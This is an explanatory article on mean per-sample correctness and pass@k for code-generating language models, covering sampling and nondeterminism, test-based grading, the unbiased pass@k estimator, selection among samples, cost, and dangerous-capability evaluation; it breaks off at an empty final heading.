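# Mean per-sample correctness and pass@k as metrics for code-generating language models

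## How a code model's answers are sampled and graded

Mean per-sample correctness and pass@k are two ways of scoring language models that write computer programs. For both, researchers give a model a programming problem, ask for a solution several times, and run each program to see whether it works. Mean per-sample correctness is the share of all attempts that work, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. A model that succeeds on only some attempts can score very differently on the two metrics, and they sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders.

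A problem is one programming task in a benchmark, with a fixed prompt and a fixed way of checking answers. A sample, or attempt, is one program that the model produces for a problem. Many current benchmarks test coding agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands. In these benchmarks, a sample is one whole run of the agent, ending in a set of changes to the code.

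### Why the same prompt gives different programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software converts these scores into probabilities, randomly draws a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, write the program as a sequence c = (c₁, …, c_T) that the model produces from a requirement r. The program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

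Temperature controls how random each draw is. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before computing probabilities, so the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. By convention, "temperature 0" means skipping the draw and always taking the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy sampling.

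Even slight randomness in sampling adds up over the length of a program. If the model picks the most likely token 99% of the time at each step, only about 13% of samples of a 200-token function will consist entirely of most likely tokens. Many of the differences are harmless, such as a changed variable name. But each token affects the ones after it, so a less likely token in the third line can lead the model to write an algorithm that does not work.

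A model's chance of solving a problem with a single sample can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. The easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest is to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string, with the scrambling function included in the prompt.

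### What still varies at temperature 0

The random draw comes from a pseudorandom number generator, and fixing its starting value (the seed) makes it repeat the same draws. But on most systems that serve models to users, a fixed seed or a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same program every time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the belief that it does as a common assumption.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

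This happens because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from that token on.

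The order of additions can change from one run to the next, but He argues that the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs) are mostly not the reason. A total does vary if the cores add to it in whatever order they finish, which is a popular explanation, but computing a model's next token typically involves no additions of that kind. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit.

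A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level GPU routines, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order of additions for the same request can change with server traffic. When He substituted kernels that keep one order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), an October paper on AI-written GPU kernels, also names batch-dependent changes in the order of additions as a central source of the variation.

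The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, the second of which keeps fewer significant digits. The paper's instability score measures how much the top token's probability varies. The score was 46.25 in BF16 and 7.95 in FP16 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model running on two GPUs and tested on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

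*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes the deliberate random draw repeatable, but only batch-invariant serving does the same for the arithmetic. The arithmetic also shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures, though there the draw causes far more of the variety. Eighty different texts may still get the same verdict and leave a benchmark score unchanged, since two programs that differ only in a comment will pass or fail together. Still, an evaluator who runs each problem once at temperature 0 has taken one draw from a narrow distribution and cannot assume that a second run would agree.

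### Running the code instead of comparing it

Evaluators used to grade generated code much as they graded machine translation, by comparing it with a reference solution. They either checked for an exact match or used BLEU, a score based on how many runs of words two texts share. This works badly for programs. A function that adds up a list with a loop does the same job as one that calls Python's built-in `sum`, but the two share little text. Changing a plus sign to a minus in the reference solution makes the program wrong but leaves the text almost identical.

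Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's samples against the reference solutions and, for each problem, plotted the scores of correct and incorrect samples separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers therefore followed some earlier work on code translation and graded by functional correctness, counting a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests. A unit test calls the program with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Chen and colleagues suggest that perhaps the best reason to judge code this way is that human developers do too.

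A set of tests is an imperfect checker. A wrong program passes if no test exposes its bug, and the problems in HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released, have on average only 7.7 tests each. A vague prompt can also lead a model to a reasonable solution that the tests reject, and a program with the right logic can fail because it exceeds a time limit. In a benchmark result, "correct" means "accepted by this checker", so the checker's mistakes affect the metrics in later sections.

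For agents that modify an existing codebase, the tests usually fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and should pass after it, so they check whether the agent completed the task. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and should still pass after it, so they check whether the agent broke anything.

### The table behind the metrics

Suppose an evaluator draws five samples for each of four problems, runs the tests, and writes 1 for a correct sample and 0 for an incorrect one. (The figures are invented.)

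| Problem | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Correct (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows n samples for one problem, here 5, of which c are correct. Mean per-sample correctness is the average of c/n over the rows, which here is 8/20, or 40%. In pass@k, k is the number of attempts the metric allows, which can be smaller than n. With k = 3, pass@k is the probability that three samples for a problem include at least one correct one.

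The table does not show the success probability p, which is the chance that one sample from this model solves this problem. The fraction c/n only estimates p, and the estimate can be poor. On the Codex problem with p = 0.17, an evaluator who drew ten samples would see no success about 16% of the time, and the row would then look just like that of an impossible problem. The value of p depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature as well as the problem, and for an agent it also depends on the tools around it.

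Code models often produce no correct sample for many of the problems in a benchmark. Yin and colleagues drew 16 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on the APPS+ benchmark. Even among the problems that human annotators had placed in the easiest tier, 59.62% had no correct sample among the 16.

### Passing every test and passing most of them

Each cell of the table holds a 0 or 1 that may summarize the results of dozens of tests. The cell holds a 1 only if every test passes, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets a 0. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in scientific software, states this rule for its main score, which is 1 only when a submission passes every applicable private test.

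Some papers give partial credit, so a program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9. They average this fraction over samples and problems and call the result AvgPassRatio, Test Suite Accuracy or the test pass rate. It is easy to confuse with mean per-sample correctness because both are averages over all samples and both are given as percentages. The Russian paper *Оценка корректности сгенерированного нейросетями кода* (Авагян, 2026; spelled Avagian in its English abstract) shows the difference using a variable X, which is 1 for each test the program passes and 0 for each test it fails. Full correctness is the product of all the Xs, so one failed test makes it 0, while Test Suite Accuracy is a weighted average of them.

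The average of the test results is never lower than their product, and it is often far higher. If a program has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, the expected share of tests passed is 90% however many tests there are. The chance of passing all of them is 35% with ten tests and about 3 in 100,000 with a hundred.

The share of tests a program passes can be useful to report. In Avagian's scheme, the weights represent how likely each group of inputs is in practice, so the weighted average estimates the chance that the program gives the right answer on a random input. Ordinary test suites have no such weights, so a test for a rare edge case counts as much as a test for everyday use. The share is also steadier when hardly any program passes every test. Chen and colleagues say the APPS paper reported it only for that reason, and they dropped it in favour of what APPS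 calls "strict accuracy".

The share also depends heavily on which tests are counted. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, reports test-level rates separately from its main results. One comparison covers 89 tasks with 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 18,051 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that changed nothing would pass all the pass-to-pass tests by definition, so it would score 88% if the two groups were pooled. *WideSWE* keeps them separate. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark that awards partial credit, guards against the same problem by calibrating each grader so that an untouched repository scores 0. The leading model there, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, but this is its average credit, which is a poor measure of how many of its runs were fully correct.

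The gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks completed can be large on long tasks. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan et al., 2026) puts coding agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with a distinct job and limited knowledge. An agent starts from a brief handoff note, has to recover the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, and then writes the code. Private tests check the result. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different real repository. The two leading models of the eleven tested passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

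In KIberblick's German trade report *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the new tests and completed 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. The two measures rank the models differently, but a difference of one assignment is far too small to show which is better. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, so completing an assignment requires getting a lot right. Still, a completion rate of 8% is much higher than it would be if test results were independent. At 63% per test, a model would complete an assignment with only 20 tests about once in 10,000 tries. Passes must therefore cluster, with models doing well throughout some assignments and badly on others.

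When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79%, but it completed the same number of assignments as before.

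## How pass@k is defined and estimated

The idea behind pass@k is slightly older than the name, and it began as a way to measure a search rather than random sampling.

### From search trials to random samples

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode into C++ programs about 15 lines long. For each line of pseudocode, a translation model proposed up to 100 candidate lines of code, each with a probability. The system combined these candidates into whole programs and tried them one at a time, starting with the most probable. In each trial, it compiled one program and ran it on public tests. The first program to pass them all became the system's answer, which then also had to pass hidden tests.

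The main metric was "success rate at B", the share of test examples that the system solved within B trials. With a budget of 100 trials, the best version of the search solved 44.7% of the examples, while the single most probable translation solved about 25%.

Chen and colleagues credit *SPoC* with pass@k, although the name does not appear in it. They kept the rule that one success among several attempts solves the problem, but changed how the attempts are generated. The search in *SPoC* tries programs in a fixed order. If none of the 100 proposals for a line was right, the search could not succeed however long it ran, which capped the success rate at 55.2% on one of the two test sets. Codex's attempts are separate random draws from the same model with the same prompt. If the model has any chance of solving a problem, enough draws will almost certainly include a solution.

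The Codex researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems are public. More than ten repositories, for example, held solutions to Codeforces contest problems. A HumanEval prompt gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, usually with examples, and the model writes the rest. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

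HumanEval no longer distinguishes between the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, puts frontier models at or above 95% and attributes most of the remaining error to noise in the dataset, though its most recent HumanEval figures are consensus estimates rather than published scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), an October review, lists even HumanEval+, a version with more tests, among the benchmarks that now serve only for comparison with earlier work. Pass@k has held up better than HumanEval, and researchers now also apply it to agents.

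The most direct way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) reported such a score with 80 samples per problem. Many of the solved problems had only one or two correct samples among the 80. If a problem's success probability is 1 in 80, a second evaluation with 80 new samples would count it as unsolved about 37% of the time.

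To reduce variance, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k, which they reported for k up to 100.

### Counting the subsets that contain no success

Suppose an evaluator has n samples for a problem, c of them correct, and wants to know how often a group of k samples would include a correct one. The evaluator can calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k among the n samples that contain at least one correct sample.

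Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n, k) groups in all. A group with no success has to come entirely from the n − c incorrect samples, so there are C(n−c, k) of those. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k samples are incorrect, every group of k samples includes a correct one, so C(n−c, k) is 0 and the estimate is 1. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its problems.

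Problem B in the earlier table had n = 5 samples, of which the second and fifth were correct, so c = 2. Its failures are samples 1, 3 and 4. For k = 2, there are ten possible pairs, and three of them (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4) contain no success, which gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The other values of k work the same way:

| k | Groups of k samples | Groups with no success | Estimated pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
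| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At k = 1 the estimate is c/n, so pass@1 averaged over problems equals mean per-sample correctness. Although the estimate in the last row is 1, five new attempts could all fail. If the true success probability is 0.4, this happens about 8% of the time.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. Before the evaluation is run, any two particular samples, such as samples 1 and 3, are independent attempts that each fail with probability 1 − p, so both fail with probability (1 − p)². Likewise, all the samples in any particular group of k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all the groups, and an average of quantities with the same expected value also has that expected value. The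 overlap between groups affects the variance but not the expected value. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) give a short proof along these lines in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, and Chen and colleagues originally proved the same result by summing over every possible value of c.

Computing the ratio directly can lead to numerical errors because C(n, k) can be very large. With n = 200 and k = 100, it is about 9 × 10⁵⁸. The code that Chen and colleagues published instead multiplies c small factors of the form 1 − k/i, with i running from n − c + 1 to n. For problem B with k = 2, this gives (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3, the same share of all-failure pairs as before.

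### Why the observed success rate gives too low an answer

A seemingly easier method is to replace p with the observed rate c/n in 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true probability of at least one success in k attempts. For problem B with k = 2, this gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is lower than the 0.7 from counting pairs.

The two answers differ because the shortcut amounts to drawing k samples from the pool of n with replacement, so it can pick the same sample twice. If that sample failed, the shortcut counts one failure as two. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly explain the matching error for pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, by noting that reusing an observed run is not equivalent to getting a new, independent outcome.

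For k = 2, the size of the error is easy to work out. The second draw picks the same sample as the first with probability 1/n. In that case, the chance that both draws are failures is 1 − p, when it should be (1 − p)². The difference between these is p(1 − p). On average, then, the shortcut overstates the chance of failure, and understates pass@2, by

p(1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.4 and n = 5, the average error is 0.048. The error for problem B is 0.06 because the error depends on how many samples succeed. For any k above 1, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. Tironi and colleagues use this property, known as Jensen's inequality, to show that the shortcut is biased downwards for all such k, except when p is 0 or 1.

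The error can be large when success is rare. For a problem with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 0.39, but the shortcut gives 0.33 on average with 200 samples. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when the number of samples was more than five times k. A model can therefore appear better merely because its evaluator drew more samples.

### Three problems from HumanEval

The three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 show how pass@k behaves as k grows. With these probabilities known, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies directly:

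| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum certain odd numbers (p = 0.17) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Unscramble a string (p = 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The columns use the same model and differ only in the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, Codex would produce about 90 correct programs for the first problem and 17 for the second, yet both problems score 1.00 because further correct samples add nothing once a group contains one. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to do well on pass@k, treats each group's score as the maximum of its k outcomes, which is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise.

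As a result, pass@k can barely change when a model's success rate changes a lot. Suppose a new version of Codex solved the first problem 50% of the time instead of 90%. The three-problem average at k = 1 would fall from 0.36 to 0.23. At k = 10 it would fall by only about 0.0003, because the chance that all ten attempts fail would still be only 1 in 1,024. By contrast, if the success probability on the hardest problem rose from 0.005 to 0.02, the average would rise by 0.005 at k = 1 but by 0.16 at k = 100.

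### Why the average success rate is not enough

A model's average success rate on a benchmark does not determine its pass@k. In the example above, the average is 0.36. A single problem with that success probability would have a pass@10 of 0.99, but the three problems together have a pass@10 of 0.63. At k = 100, the corresponding values are almost exactly 1 and 0.80.

The calculation fails because it assumes the same success rate on every problem. Codex's successes are mostly on the easy problem, which needs only a few attempts, and they don't make the hard one more likely to be solved. The evaluator has to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu specify. The invented table from the previous section illustrates this. Its four problems have pass@3 values of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, estimated from their sample counts, and these average 0.625. Putting the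 overall success rate of 40% into the formula would give 0.784.

Unlike the bias of the shortcut, which shrinks towards zero as more samples are drawn per problem, this error would remain even if the average success rate were known exactly. pass@k depends on the whole distribution of success probabilities across problems, and at large k the hardest problems matter most.

On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt, which is exponential decay. Earlier work had found that the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) investigated why. Results from Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems confirmed that individual problems follow the exponential pattern. The average improves more slowly because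 a small fraction of problems have extremely low success probabilities, and these account for nearly all the remaining failures as k grows.

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average 0.5, and the average chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 11. If every problem had a success probability of exactly 0.5, that chance would be 1 in 1,024.

### When k is larger than the number of samples

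The counting method needs at least k samples per problem. For example, it can't estimate pass@100 from 16 samples, because they contain no groups of 100. The shortcut formula still returns a number in this case, but the 16 samples may not contain enough information to estimate pass@100.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem. With one sample per problem, both models pass about half of their samples and can't be told apart from the results. Yet pass@2 is 0.5 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

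Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. They treat the problems as random draws from a larger population and consider only how many problems had no successes, one success, two successes and so on. With n samples per problem, these counts determine pass@k for every k up to n. For k greater than n, different distributions of success probabilities can produce the same counts but different values of pass@k, so testing more problems does not help if n stays the same.

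To see how much this matters in practice, they took public data with 10,000 samples per problem and calculated what an evaluator with only 16 could have concluded about pass@1,000. They did this for four combinations of a Llama model and a benchmark, three in mathematics and one in competitive programming. Even with unlimited problems, the highest failure rate consistent with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the combination. But with 64 samples per problem, the range for the two models on the MATH benchmark narrowed to about 3%.

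Anyone who forecasts pass@k for k greater than n therefore has to assume something about the shape of the distribution, which can be reasonable. Tironi and colleagues fitted a flexible family of curves to results from mathematics and science benchmarks, using ten samples per problem, and estimated the average of pass@1 to pass@60. Their estimates differed from a reference based on 80 samples by 2.86 percentage points on average, compared with 5.13 for the shortcut. But they recommend the counting method whenever there are enough samples for it. Anyone who reports pass@1000 from 16 samples should say that it is a forecast.

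### What counts as an independent attempt

Multiplying the failure probabilities to get (1 − p)^k is valid only if the k attempts at a problem are independent and each has the same success probability p. Singh and Singh call this assumption the usual premise of pass@k evaluation. In practice, the prompt, sampling settings, time limits and checker must stay fixed, and no attempt can affect another.

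Independent samples are easy to get for short functions, where each sample is a separate call to the model. With agents, one run can change files or have other side effects, so the evaluator has to reset the environment before the next. Retries with feedback are not independent, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. The Aider Polyglot leaderboard, for example, gives a model a second attempt after it has seen the test results. That is a sensible way to test debugging, but the score is not pass@2 in the sense used here.

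A more basic mistake is to treat the test cases of one submission as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that passed. It compares two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests. The one that passes 4 out of 10 gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and the one that passes 2 out of 5 gets 1.000.

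Under the usual rule that a correct program must pass every test, neither program is correct, so each submission is one failed attempt, with n = 1 and c = 0. One attempt is enough to estimate only pass@1, and the estimate is 0. The misapplied formula computes the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes. This is so lenient that, with ten tests, a program that passes only six gets a perfect score. The tests are also not independent attempts, since they all run the same program and a single bug can make many of them fail.

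It is unclear how common this mistake is. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to "current implementations", but the only one they identify is in CodeBench, their own benchmark. They report that it inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, using simulated agents rather than real ones. Even without data, the example with two submissions shows that the calculation is wrong.

The paper's proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is the original estimator with n set to the number of independent runs and c to the number that pass fully. This fixes the error, but the new name is misleading. The paper describes the metric as the probability that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, which is true only for k = 1. At k = 5, the value used in the paper's experiments, the metric is the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

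## When one success among many attempts is useful

If a model fails 99 times on a problem and succeeds once, pass@100 counts the problem as solved. This scoring makes sense if someone can find the one working program among the hundred.

### An oracle that knows the tests

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a hypothetical system that draws k samples and lets an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best one. They note that programmers often run their code, fix it and run it again until the tests pass. Drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly approximates this process. When a developer has good tests and each attempt takes little time or money, failed attempts do little harm.

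Autocomplete is different because the tool has to pick one program to show. No tests exist yet for the function the user is about to write, and a tool that showed a hundred versions of it would be unusable. Chen and colleagues therefore tried rules that choose a sample without running the tests. It helped to choose the program with the highest mean log-probability, which is the average log of the probability the model gave each token. Using the sum instead could do slightly worse than a random pick. The sum falls with every extra token, so it favours short programs.

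Their results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, are now only of historical interest as scores, but they show how much the choice matters:

| How the system gets its answer | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| Draw one sample | 37.7% |
| Draw 100 and take the highest mean log-probability | 44.5% |
| Draw 100 and take one that passes the tests | 77.5% |

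The last row is pass@100. A user without tests can get at most the score in the middle row, which is 33 percentage points lower. The ranking rule improved on a single sample by 6.8 points, about a sixth of the 39.8 points that the oracle added.

### What can stand in for the oracle

A proof checker comes closest to perfect verification. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, the checker accepts it only if every step is valid. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats this as true oracle verification because a wrong proof never passes. The checker may run out of time on a correct proof, but the usual remedy is to draw more samples.

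For ordinary programs, the nearest equivalent is a test suite that existed before the model started. A developer who wants a faster version of an existing function can compare each candidate with the old one on thousands of inputs. New features are harder to check. In benchmarks built from the history of real repositories, human developers typically added the tests for a feature together with their solution, so nobody had the tests before the feature was written.

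A model can write the missing tests itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, drew 64 programs per problem, used model-written tests to choose one, and then graded the choice with hidden tests. Some of their results with unaltered prompts were:

| Benchmark | Model | One sample | Chosen from 64 | At least one correct in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 84.8% | 85.2% | 93.3% |
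| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.3% |
| MBPP (simple Python tasks) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

The tests yielded about two thirds of the possible gain in the LiveCodeBench row and almost none in the first row. The two models' pass@64 scores are fairly close, so they would not have revealed this difference.

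Model-written tests can also fail in a predictable way, by repeating the mistake in the program. He et al. inserted a misleading sentence into each problem description while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the share of problems with at least one correct program among the 64 fell by 6.5 points, but the success rate of the chosen programs fell by 13.8 points. The model had written fewer tests with inputs that contradicted the misleading sentence. When the researchers removed that sentence from the test-writing prompt and kept the same programs, the system chose a wrong program over a correct one less often.

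A person can also read several suggestions and choose one, though how well this works depends on the person. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 students who had completed one introductory programming course. They tested the generated code automatically instead of asking the students to judge it, partly because many participants in an earlier study had accepted incorrect programs. An experienced developer will catch more errors but has to spend time reviewing each candidate, and a patch to a large codebase can take longer than a ten-line function.

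### Repeated sampling with and without a checker

Drawing many samples is one way to use more computing power when a model answers, instead of using it to train a better model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem. The paper calls the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage", which for code is the same as pass@k.

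On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. A problem counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the repository's tests, so the 56% score assumes an oracle that can pick out a correct attempt.

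Extra samples can help much less when no checker is available to identify a correct answer. On 128 ordinary-language mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to choose a final answer by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with a vote weighted by those scores. With the extra 9,900 samples, the most that any of these methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears only three times in 10,000 samples doesn't change the result.

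Selection without hidden tests can now capture most of the gain from repeated attempts. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Critics rejected patches that looked wrong, and comparators then voted on pairs of the remaining patches. A single run solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight runs solved 79.0%. The patches the system chose solved 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single run.

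This result is weaker support for large k than it may appear, because eight runs leave far fewer wrong answers to sort through than 10,000 samples do. Doubling the runs to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, so there was little to gain from more attempts. In 89% of the problems that the system still failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

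Giving the comparator access to the repository also improved its choices. On a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that this access raised the share of problems solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, while coverage stayed at 79.2%. A model-based checker, however, lowered the success rate of a different coding agent in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). The agent solved 32.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with one run, but only 25.1% after the checker filtered its patches, because the checker rejected some correct patches and there was no other attempt to use instead.

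### What k attempts cost

A pass@10 score can require ten times as much computing as a pass@1 score, so comparing one model's pass@10 with another's pass@1 is fair only if the cost is part of the comparison. Cheap models can come out well. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues calculated the following for SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for each model:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
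|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The comparison favours the DeepSeek model because it leaves out the cost of choosing among the model's five attempts, which was done with the benchmark's own tests. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues included the cost of judging, the advantage was no longer clear. Their system reached 76.16% at $1.10 per problem, while a reference result for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking was 76.4% at $1.05. The two sets of runs used different settings and budgets, however.

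The best way to use a fixed amount of computation also depends on the task. On MATH, Brown and colleagues always got higher coverage by sampling the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model many times than by using the same computation to sample the 70-billion-parameter model fewer times. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the larger model was almost always better.

A system with a trustworthy checker can stop at the first success, so it often needs far fewer than k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts with a limit of k is (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p. For the three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, a limit of 100 gives averages of about 1.1, 5.9 and 79 attempts. Most of the attempts therefore go to the hardest problem, and there is still a 61% chance that all 100 attempts at it fail.

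The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related pattern when it varied how long an agent could work on difficult challenges. AISI divided total spending by the number of successes at each budget. This cost per success was high for very small budgets, which allow few successes, then fell as budgets grew, and eventually rose again as the extra spending went to runs that had already gone wrong.

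### Finding out whether a model can do something at all

An attacker using a model to carry out a cyberattack can try again after a failure, and one success may be enough. The model's average attempt therefore matters little when assessing whether it could carry out the attack. For such questions, a low success rate is very different from zero, and pass@k at large k separates the two far better than the mean does, as it did for the string problem that Codex rarely solved.

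Evaluators of dangerous capabilities make the same case for large budgets, though they usually extend a single run rather than add separate attempts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used, with no plateau observed, so a test with a small budget would have understated what the models could do.

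*Large Language Monkeys* reports that Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, while no model in the Pythia family solved any with 10,000. A model that fails on every sample may still be able to solve the problem. If n independent samples all fail, the probability of success per sample could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 3% after 100 samples and 0.03% after 10,000.

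Failure after thousands of attempts can also point to a mistake in the benchmark. In a sample of 128 school-level mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found only one for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts, and that listed answer was wrong. Iyengar counted 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted coding agents had solved. Each could be very hard or have tests that reject reasonable solutions, and someone has to read the problem to find out which.

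### Estimating what training could reinforce

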